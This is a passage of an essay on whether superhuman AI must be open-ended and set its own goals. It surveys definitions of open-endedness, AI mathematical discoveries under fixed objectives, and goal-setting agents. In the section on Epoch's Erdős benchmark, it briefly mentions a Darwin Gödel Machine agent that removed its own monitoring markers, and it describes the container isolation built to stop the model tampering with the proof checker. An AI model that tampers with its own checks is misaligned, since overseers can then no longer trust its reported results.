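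The paper's appendices contain three more possible replies. One concerns uncertainty from pure chance, which no amount of learning can remove. According to Hughes and colleagues, averaging the loss collapses this uncertainty. That works for the noisy television, where chance makes every frame equally hard to predict. In the random walk, however, chance accumulates, and the average loss grows with it. They also suggest that in practice it may help to subtract an estimate of this uncertainty from the loss. That would leave nothing for the random walk, which would then correctly fail to count as open-ended. But evolution also depends on random mutations, so subtracting everything due to chance might remove a good deal of its novelty.

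In another appendix, Hughes and colleagues give a more practical version of learnability, in which a longer history only has to be unlikely to make a prediction worse. This version is stricter for the walk, although they call it weaker. An observer who has seen step 3 predicts step 9 worse than one who stopped at step 2 about 44 percent of the time, because a single step can easily lead in the wrong direction. The walk therefore fails this test unless the permitted probability of a worse prediction is very high. Any noisy system in which one more artifact helps only a little would fail in the same way, and that probably includes most research labs.

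They also restate the definition in terms of compression. A system is novel if later artifacts take more bits to describe, given what the observer has seen so far, and learnable if a longer history reduces that number. They conjecture that this is equivalent to the original definition under appropriate conditions. The random walk also meets this definition. Describing a future position to a fixed precision takes about one extra bit each time the number of steps ahead quadruples.

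### Other definitions

In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) also define open-endedness relative to an observer, but they require only novelty. A process is open-ended if, at every point, it will later produce something the observer considers new. They acknowledge that this includes trivial cases, such as an agent whose goals are to count to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Hughes and colleagues' definition handles this case better, since an observer who has spotted the pattern predicts every number perfectly and finds no novelty.

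Sigaud and colleagues propose two remedies. The observer could accept only what is "interestingly new", or the system could be required to produce new kinds of goals as well as new goals of one kind. They concede that new kinds of goals can also be trivial.

They are more explicit than Hughes and colleagues about where goals come from. In their framework, goals may come from the environment, from other people or agents, or from the agent itself, and any of these can be open-ended. An agent that generates its own goals may still not be open-ended, because it might keep choosing from the same limited set.

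The paper also addresses the problem that nobody can watch a process forever to see whether it keeps going. It suggests counting the new goals an agent discovers over time and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the total keeps growing, even slowly, and not if it levels off. This is workable, but a curve can rise for a long time before it flattens, and somebody still has to decide which goals count as new.

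*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes a definition by Banzhaf and colleagues that handles the random walk more directly. It distinguishes a system's states, the model that describes them, and the metamodel, which supplies the terms in which the model is written. Changes in the states alone are variation, changes in the model are innovation, and changes in the metamodel are transformation. An open-ended system has to keep producing innovation and transformation. A random walk fails because it only produces new positions under the same rule. Applying the definition requires someone to decide which changes fit the existing model and which call for a new one.

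Zhu and Van Roy make the most direct published criticism in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They object that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent is getting better at anything, because it could keep producing new, learnable strategies without acquiring any information that improves its performance. Sigaud and colleagues call this the main limitation of their own definition.

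Zhu and Van Roy's alternative definition uses bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward without knowing at first how good each action is. The definition relies on the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to earn a given average reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the minimum information needed grows in proportion to time. Most standard bandit problems are not open-ended by this definition, including common ones with infinitely many actions.

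They also construct one that passes. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. The values average −1, but roughly one in six is positive. The agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. Turning on switches blindly loses reward on average, so the agent has to learn which ones have positive values, and there are always more to learn about. An agent that only ever considers the first hundred switches eventually stops improving, while one that starts with a few and gradually considers more can keep improving.

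The reward rule in this example never changes, so under Zhu and Van Roy's definition a fixed objective can sustain endless useful learning. This contradicts the general claim that it cannot. The result is limited because the definition covers only bandits, the designer has to supply the schedule for considering more switches, and learning about a row of switches is far from inventing something. Still, the example shows that the claim does not hold for all objectives, so it needs a premise about what real objectives are like.

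### The argument in steps

Hughes and colleagues make their case for the title claim in a few sentences of the introduction, and most of the paper concerns how to build open-ended systems. Written out, the reasoning looks like this:

1. An artificial superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
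3. Open-ended invention is one of the tasks at which a superhuman intelligence must surpass people.
4. Therefore a superhuman intelligence must be open-ended.
5. Foundation models trained on fixed data are not open-ended, and more training of the same kind is unlikely to make them so.
6. Therefore reaching superhuman intelligence will take something more, most likely a combination of foundation models and open-ended algorithms.

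The paper never states the third step, and the conclusion does not follow without it. "A wide range of tasks" need not include invention. A system that outperformed every doctor, lawyer, translator and programmer would be superhuman at a wide range of tasks, even if it never discovered anything. One could reply that nobody should call a system superintelligent if people are still better at science. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes the claim true largely by definition.

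Even if the range includes invention, the invention need not be endless. The definition compares the system with individual people, and no individual makes discoveries forever, although society does by passing knowledge from one generation to the next. A system that made better discoveries than any scientist for fifty years and then ran out would be superhuman at research, but open-ended only over a fifty-year horizon. The premises would imply endless discovery only if they required the system to match humanity as a whole over its entire future, which is a much higher standard.

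A system can also be superhuman and have nothing left to discover. A perfect Go player would beat everybody, but its strategy would never change, so later versions of it would not be novel. Science is so much broader than Go that nobody should expect a system to exhaust it soon, which is a good reason to think that a superintelligence would keep making discoveries for a long time. But this is a prediction about science and does not follow from the meaning of "superintelligence".

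The choice of observer causes a further problem. Hughes and colleagues point out that AlphaZero eventually stops being learnable to an average Go player, who cannot work out what to take from such unusual play. They expect the same of an open-ended system whose artifacts become too complex for people, and they treat this as a safety concern. But then a superintelligence that exceeded human understanding would no longer be open-ended to human observers. It would still be superintelligent, although the paper calls open-endedness essential to superintelligence.

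They could reply that the relevant observer might be something else, since the definition allows any observer, including the system itself. But then the claim is only that some observer would find the system open-ended, which is also true of a random walk. To make the claim both true and informative, they would need to specify an observer with sensible interests and enough capacity to keep up with the system. They speculate that all reasonable observers might eventually agree about which systems are open-ended, but leave this as an open question.

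### Necessary, or just faster

The paper makes a conceptual claim and an empirical one in similar language. "Essential property" and "by definition" belong to the conceptual claim. When defending the step about foundation models, however, Hughes and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it is impossible to assemble a dataset from which a model could learn open-endedness. They think it unlikely that anyone could efficiently collect such a dataset in advance, because producing novelty requires continual adjustment to what has already been produced and to what the observer now believes. They write that the "fastest path" will take inspiration from the scientific method's cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revised knowledge.

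This empirical claim is more modest and more plausible, and it leaves room for other routes. In an appendix, they point out that an algorithm of the sort Clune proposed for generating general AI need not be open-ended. One built to pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, could stop producing anything new once it succeeded.

The 2024 paper outlines four overlapping routes to open-ended foundation models. The first is reinforcement learning, with language models steering exploration towards what people find interesting. The second is self-improvement, in which a model generates and judges its own training material. The others are automatic generation of tasks and evolutionary algorithms that use language models to propose changes. Most systems from 2025 and 2026 that are presented as open-ended follow at least one of these routes. *ROTATE* (2025), for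 example, generates training partners for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, and the paper includes an appendix arguing that the method satisfies the 2024 definition.

Later statements by proponents tend to be narrower. In a 2025 talk, summarised in Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), Hughes argued that AI has to innovate to do science, and that automating innovation requires open-endedness. This version starts with invention, so it avoids the doubtful step from many tasks to invention. It still leaves open why innovation must be endless, since a system could make a hundred valuable discoveries and then stop. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, calls open-endedness a "promising path" past the limits of static datasets, which is easier to defend than calling it essential.

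### The prediction of a plateau

In the fifth step, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also forecast that improving foundation models by scaling alone, on passively collected data, "will soon plateau" and would not be enough to reach superhuman intelligence. They reasoned that developers might run out of high-quality text and images, and that a dataset would have to show how discoveries come about, which people seldom record neatly. The forecast is hard to score because it has no date or measure.

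Developers also changed their methods before anyone could observe a clear plateau. From late 2024 they relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, using programs that checked the models' answers to supply the reward. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Much of the new training data came from the models' own attempts, so developers no longer depended on passive data alone.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came closer to a direct test. OpenAI presented it as an advance in scaling the older kind of training. It was better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, but in OpenAI's own comparison it did far worse on competition mathematics than o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. This suggests that scaling passive training had become a poor way to improve mathematical reasoning, but it does not show that such scaling had stopped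 working.

The shift therefore supports Hughes and colleagues' argument about the weakness of passive data. The leading developers acted as though such data was not enough, and turned to something closer to the cycle of trial and correction that the paper recommends.

Whether the shift also supports open-endedness is another matter. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, observe that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checking is cheap, formal and automatic, as in code, mathematics and algorithm design. In those fields, people supply the standard of success from outside. Cao and Yang rank systems by how much of this frame they can change for themselves:

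| Level | What the system can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answer within a given frame, without a loop of checking and improvement | Standard language-model assistants |
| 1 | Improve its answers repeatedly against a fixed check | AlphaEvolve |
| 2 | Build some reusable concepts or search a wider space of research ideas, with outside evaluation | The AI Scientist |
| 3 | Invent its own concepts and revise its own standards of success | No clear example |

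This classification is based on argument, not measurements, and its top level is demanding, since human researchers also take most of their concepts and standards from others. But Cao and Yang are right about where most of the headline results come from, and those results depended on checks that people had written. So far, the record of 2025 and 2026 is evidence against the claim that progress needs a system to change its own frame.

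Hughes and colleagues could answer that reinforcement learning is the first of their four routes, and that they count AlphaGo, which learned by reinforcement towards a fixed objective, as an open-ended system. If that kind of learning is enough for open-endedness, the recent gains support them. But then a system can be open-ended while pursuing an objective that people have set, and the 2024 argument, even if sound, gives no reason to think that a superintelligence must choose its own goals.

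## Superhuman discoveries made under objectives set by people

AI systems have repeatedly surpassed the best human work on problems that people set for them. People who doubt that superhuman innovation needs self-set goals can cite this record. When people state a problem and supply a way to score answers, a powerful enough search finds new ideas because they score well, even if nothing in the system looks for novelty.

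### AlphaGo

DeepMind gave AlphaGo the rules of Go, a reward for winning and records of games between strong human players. The program learned to imitate those players and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game, which it won, puzzled experts, and some commentators took it for a mistake. The part of AlphaGo that predicted human moves put the chance of a person playing it at about one in 10,000.

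A 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee Sedol. People supplied only the rules and a reward for winning, with no bonus for surprising play, and the program found the strategies.

The fixed objective did not mislead AlphaGo as it had misled the maze robots. AlphaGo was trained to win, which is the actual aim of Go, while the robots were scored on their closeness to the goal, which is only a rough sign of being on the right route. Self-play also provides an opponent of about equal strength at every stage, so even a beginner wins some games and can learn from them. Most research problems lack both advantages. For example, a mathematician whose proof fails usually gets no score for having come close.

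### FunSearch

Google DeepMind (2023) presented FunSearch as the first use of a language model to make discoveries in open mathematical problems. The main example in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) is the cap set problem.

Three different points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2 form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of such points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one in a given number of dimensions. Two dimensions give nine points, and the largest cap set has four. Eight dimensions give 6,561 points and about 7 million lines, so nobody can try every possible set. But a program can easily check a proposed set. For a set of 512 points, it only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point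 on the pair's line is not in the set.

1. People write the evaluator and most of a program. The program goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. They leave open only the function that assigns the priorities.
2. FunSearch starts with a trivial function, such as one that gives every point the same priority, and stores it in an archive.
3. It picks a couple of good functions from the archive and prompts a language model to write a better one.
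4. The evaluator runs the new function. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set, and otherwise stores it with its score.
5. FunSearch goes back to step 3, and may do so millions of times.

If every point has the same priority, the program works through them in numerical order. In eight dimensions it selects the 256 points with no 2 among their coordinates. The best set mathematicians had found has 496 points, and FunSearch produced a priority function that gives 512. In dimensions three to seven, FunSearch only matched the known records.

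People chose the problem, wrote the evaluator, and decided that a solution should take the form of a priority function, a choice that mattered a lot. FunSearch produced the function, which is short enough for a mathematician to read.

### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, appeared in May 2025 and can edit whole programs. Its users write a problem statement in ordinary language, a simple starting program and an evaluator. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from its archive, uses language models to propose changes, compiles and scores the results, and returns only the correct, high-scoring programs to the archive.

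DeepMind first tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent. Two of the improvements were:

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications needed to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 | 48 |
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |

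Saving one multiplication matters because a programmer can divide a large matrix into 16 blocks, treat them as the entries of a 4×4 matrix, and use the same method again to multiply the blocks. The number of multiplications for an n×n matrix then grows like n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 before. A method from 1970 needed only 46 multiplications, but it works only when a × b equals b × a, which is not generally true of blocks. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon improved on AlphaEvolve's method with one that also uses 48 multiplications but doesn't need complex numbers.

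The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The system rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). It also found an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants also had to prove that no better arrangement exists, which an arrangement alone can't show.

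*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months adjusting their goals because they discovered hidden constraints only as the experiments went on. A score that omits a constraint rewards programs that violate it. The objective stays fixed within a search run, but people revise it between runs, and some of the creative work lies in those revisions.

Other groups have built similar systems. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, which suggests that the method does not depend on anything only DeepMind has. AlphaEvolve also has practical uses, including scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits.

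### Variety in the service of a score

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both keep many programs that are not the best. FunSearch divides its archive into "islands" that evolve separately. It periodically empties the weaker half of the islands and restarts each one with a good program from a stronger island. AlphaEvolve uses islands or a MAP-Elites grid, which might separate programs by length and complexity.

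Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, these designs keep stepping stones without giving up the objective. The variety is useful only during the search, and people choose the final program by its score.

The language model also helps the search avoid dead ends. When Woolley and Stanley tried to re-evolve Picbreeder's Skull, their program changed its networks at random, and random changes rarely help. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human code what a sensible change looks like. So besides the problem and the score, people also supply, through the training data, much of the judgement about what to try next.

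### Proof checkers as evaluators

AlphaEvolve needs problems whose answers a program can score directly, such as a set of points or an algorithm. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the vast majority of open mathematical problems instead ask for a proof of a general statement.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, makes many of these problems checkable as well. A mathematician writes the statement in Lean, and Lean's proof checker, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The verdict is binary, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

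In 2022 OpenAI trained a prover that solved some high-school competition problems in Lean. DeepMind's AlphaProof went much further in 2024. A language model translated about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof learned by searching for proofs much as AlphaGo searched for moves. Each proof that Lean accepted became training data. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the six problems into Lean and AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two in combinatorics. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, although some solutions took days and contestants get only a few hours.

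During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of any problem it was stuck on and trained on those until it could solve the original. This resembles how POET builds up to hard courses through other courses, but AlphaProof's variations all served a goal that people had chosen.

Researchers then applied proof search to open problems, especially those of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many varied questions. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and reported nine proofs or disproofs. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. Whether it had resolved a fifth depended on what Erdős meant by "density". It had settled two of the three parts of another and proved only a variant of the last. Two of the seven problems were still open, although Lean had accepted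 every proof.

### Epoch's Erdős problems

Announcements by AI companies are a poor guide to what their systems can do, since they usually leave out the failures and can be wrong. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that catalogues the problems, corrected him.

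Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore fixed a list of conjectures in advance. Bloom chose 68 from the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026, looking for the hardest and most interesting. If a person solved any of them, the solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

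| Who tried | Solved (of 68) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 each |
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, including repeated attempts with larger budgets | 5 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000 in computing and produced the five solutions, but most of the problems were not solved in any attempt. The last row comes from Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which credits many of the later solutions to a release by OpenAI in October.

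One of the five is a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made arbitrarily small when n is large enough.

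People supplied the Lean statement, a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers and the proof checker, and they gave no hints during the run. To keep the checker out of the model's reach, they ran the two in separate isolated containers and passed only the text of the proof to the checker. The checker rejected any proof whose statement differed from Epoch's copy or that added an assumption. A trick like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its own monitoring markers would not have worked.

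### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open mathematical problems, written largely by an unreleased model and arranged in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI said most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

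*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems OpenAI posed at about 4,000. OpenAI claimed full solutions in 63 percent of the 372 groups, or about 234, and solutions of special cases in another 27 percent. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. It has not published the problems the model failed to solve, and it released prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much help the other prompts contained.

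Some of the claims are very large, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs in the release. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the manuscript horribly written and said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". If the proof holds up, it is a better example than AlphaGo's 37th move of a strange idea produced by pursuing a fixed goal.

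Another manuscript claims a method for multiplying matrices in about n^2.25 steps, compared with roughly n^2.37 for the earlier record. AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications correspond to n^2.79, though it was searching for the best method for one small matrix size. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI published a proof in late November that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent in its model of arithmetic, with the main claims formalised in Lean.

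### How much people have checked

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, one of which had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

Lean proofs accompany about 42 percent of the main results, a figure that news reports were still giving at the end of November. The rest have proofs that no machine has checked, and human experts have worked through few of them. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in Lean matched the original problems. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that the October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, but he did not know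 whether anyone understood it yet (72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times).

OpenAI's claims about two of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, show that a Lean proof can still be disputed. In September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which it denies. If they are right, people contributed data and ideas to the solution as well as setting the problem.

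The other claim, from late October, is that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed in November that the Lean statement corresponds to the first part of the prize problem, though they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof. The disagreement is about whether OpenAI proved the right statement, which Lean cannot check.

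In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis obtained with Claude. 72news.ru reported that researchers had verified it, but that report is weak evidence that such a famous problem has been solved.

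### Narrow systems, cheap checks and the choice of problem

Open-endedness researchers can accept many of these results and still deny that search under a fixed objective amounts to superhuman innovation. Hughes and colleagues called AlphaGo narrow, which was fair. FunSearch was also narrow because it needed a new skeleton for each problem. The October release is harder to dismiss as narrow, since one model produced results in most areas of mathematics, apparently with little or no adaptation to each. But mathematics, unlike most sciences, does not require trials or experiments.

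One objection is that such systems need an evaluator that takes little compute. This applies fully to AlphaEvolve, which can't select among programs without a score. Proof checkers have weakened the objection, because they can check a proof of any statement that somebody can write in Lean. However, Lean's library lacks some of the necessary definitions, and a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it.

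A model may also not need an automatic check during the search. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Shein (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, calls the system a general-purpose reasoning model. Mathematicians checked the proof themselves, and nine of them wrote a companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Models like this probably learned to reason partly from answers that programs could score, so automatic checks may have made much of their contribution during training.

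Without a checker, people have to decide which answers to believe. First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research, needed thirty referees to grade 39 submissions in its second round. They passed at least one submission on seven of the ten problems, but people will have to repeat the grading for every new system. Evaluation is harder still in subjects where even experts disagree about what counts as success. The machine-learning papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned from agents failed on questions of that kind, and The AI Scientist's one success at a workshop is little evidence to the contrary.

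People also chose nearly all the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems and not the ability to find them, which is the harder part in much of mathematics. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results on the way to a larger proof) is often much more difficult than proving them. This observation also counts in the systems' favour, because a model that proves a famous conjecture has to come up with lemmas that nobody gave it, even though people chose the conjecture.

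In a few cases a system may have supplied the main question too. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a formula in particle physics that GPT-5.2 conjectured and another OpenAI model then proved, in work with physicists at several universities. Several mathematicians suspected that the model behind the October release had posed some of its questions itself, because they were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. Even if the mathematicians are right, OpenAI had set the model to work on mathematics and decided which answers were worth publishing.

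## Whether endless novelty requires a system that sets its own goals

AI systems have set mathematical records on problems that people chose, so a system can make a discovery without choosing its own goals. Endless discovery might still require a system that does. That question is hard to judge because four different things are easy to run together:

1. A system keeps turning out new products, such as new ways to play Go.
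2. A module that people designed keeps turning out new problems, and a learner works on whatever it receives.
3. An agent invents goals and adopts them, so the same program decides what to attempt and then attempts it.
4. A system changes the standard that decides which of its results survive.

Having one of these does not guarantee another. Sigaud and colleagues pointed out that an agent may keep choosing from a limited set of its own goals. A system that rewrites its own standard may lower it until everything passes.

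The table below applies these distinctions to seven systems. The selection rule is whatever decides which results a system keeps and builds on. Voyager, the only system not mentioned earlier, is a 2023 program that plays the video game Minecraft.

| System | What keeps varying | Who set the selection rule | Can the system change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Ways of playing Go | DeepMind: win the game | No |
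| POET | Obstacle courses and the walkers that cross them | Wang and colleagues: move forward, on courses neither too easy nor too hard | No |
| Picbreeder | Pictures | Each visitor, by taste | The software can't, but visitors can at every click |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | The user who writes the evaluator | No, though users revise it between runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents | Zhang and colleagues: solve benchmark tasks | No |
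| Voyager | Minecraft tasks and the programs that carry them out | Its developers, in a standing instruction | No, though it chooses each task |
| Biological evolution | Organisms and their ways of life | Nobody: whatever survives and reproduces persists | Only locally: organisms change what survival takes |

Most of the artificial systems would eventually run out of new things, so "keeps varying" overstates what they do. Evolution, the standard example of endless novelty, has by far the longest record, and it has run under the same general rule throughout. Defenders of self-set goals can fairly reply that this rule specifies no outcome, and that what it favours in practice shifts whenever a new species appears.

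The 2024 definition of open-endedness requires only that a system produce new artifacts that an observer can learn from, so AlphaGo and POET both qualify. Hughes and colleagues add that when an agent sets its own goals, the series of goals can also be open-ended. On that view, a goal is a kind of artifact, and a system can be open-ended without setting its own goals.

### The case for agents that choose their own goals

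The fullest case for self-set goals comes from developmental robotics, a field that models how children learn. Children play without anybody assigning them tasks, and they pick up skills that nobody planned. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for an agent that generates and pursues its own goals. One of them, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, has worked on such agents since the 2000s. (Hughes and colleagues cite the 2022 journal version of this survey.)

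*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning limits what an agent can learn because engineers write the tasks and rewards beforehand. Training on many tasks instead of one raises that limit but doesn't remove it. The paper therefore calls such training necessary but not sufficient for open-ended learning, and concludes that the agent has to generate goals itself.

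For this to work in a program, a goal needs a precise form. Colas and colleagues define it as a pair: a compact description, and a function that measures progress towards what the description specifies. For a robot arm, the description might be the target position of a block, and the function might return a higher score the closer the block gets. For "grow any blue object", the function might just answer yes or no. The agent then repeats a loop:

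1. Observe the current situation.
2. Pick a goal from the space of goals it can represent.
3. Act in pursuit of that goal, and store what happened in memory.
4. Go back over stored attempts and relabel some with other goals. If the arm aimed for the left edge of the table and pushed the block to the right edge, the attempt becomes a lesson in reaching the right edge.
5. Score the attempts with the agent's own progress function, and adjust its behaviour accordingly.
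6. Where the design allows it, update the descriptions of goals, the progress function and the rule for picking goals. Then start again.

Agents that set their own goals and receive no external reward differ in how much they learn for themselves. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it picks its own goals, even if engineers wrote the list of possible goals and the function that scores its success. In most of the work they survey, engineers wrote both. A few agents also learn to score themselves, for example by estimating how many steps separate the current state from the goal.

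### How such an agent picks its next goal

Picking goals at random wastes most of the agent's time, since many will be trivial or impossible. One remedy is to prefer goals that the agent reaches about half the time. Another is to prefer goals unlike earlier ones, as novelty search does with behaviours. A third is to estimate learning progress, meaning how fast the agent's success rate on each goal is changing, and practise where the change is largest. One version, which Colas and colleagues describe, multiplies the size of the change by the share of attempts that still fail:

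priority = (1 − success rate) × size of the recent change in success rate

Suppose a household robot has five goals.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Success rate now | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Stack two blocks | 10% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Climb stairs | 90% | 70% | 0.06 |
| Guess a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Walk through a wall | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The robot practises stacking blocks, which it is getting better at, and sometimes returns to the stairs, which it has begun to forget how to climb. If it preferred goals of medium difficulty, it would keep returning to the coin toss, where practice doesn't help. The p × (1 − p) score that Rutherford and colleagues proposed for training levels has the same weakness wherever luck decides the result.

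Methods in this family have taught robots to walk, handle soft objects and use one tool to get another. Colas and colleagues admit that it is hard to measure such an agent's general ability. The experimenter cannot list its possible skills beforehand, so any fixed test covers only the skills the experimenter thought of.

An agent that sets its own goals can learn a broad range of skills and still not learn endlessly. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes the agent as moving from easy goals to harder ones "until all achievable skills have been mastered". It then has nothing left to learn, just like an agent that has finished a list of goals set by someone else.

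Many agents draw their goals from situations they have already met, or from a model trained on them, so their goals stay within the range of their past experience. Colas and colleagues say this drastically limits the discovery of new behaviour. Their algorithm, IMAGINE, instead recombines goals expressed in language. An agent that knows "grow a red plant" and "pick up a blue lamp" could set itself "grow a blue plant", even if it has never seen one. This improved exploration and generalisation. XLand's task generator also builds new goals by recombining a small vocabulary, but it is outside the agent. If both combine the same words in the same way, the supply of goals is the same whether the generator is inside or outside the agent.

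### Voyager

Language models gave goal-setting agents a much larger vocabulary. Voyager, built by a group from Nvidia, Caltech and other institutions, is the best-known example. Minecraft has no set ending: players dig up materials, build tools from them and use those tools to reach further materials. Voyager ran on GPT-4, whose weights stayed fixed, in a cycle:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the character's possessions, surroundings and past successes and failures, and proposes the next task, such as making an iron pickaxe.
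2. GPT-4 writes a program to carry out the task, drawing on programs that worked before.
3. The game runs the program. Error messages and the resulting state of the game go back to GPT-4, which revises the code.
4. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the character has done the task. If so, Voyager stores the program in a library of skills. If several revisions fail, it asks for a different task.

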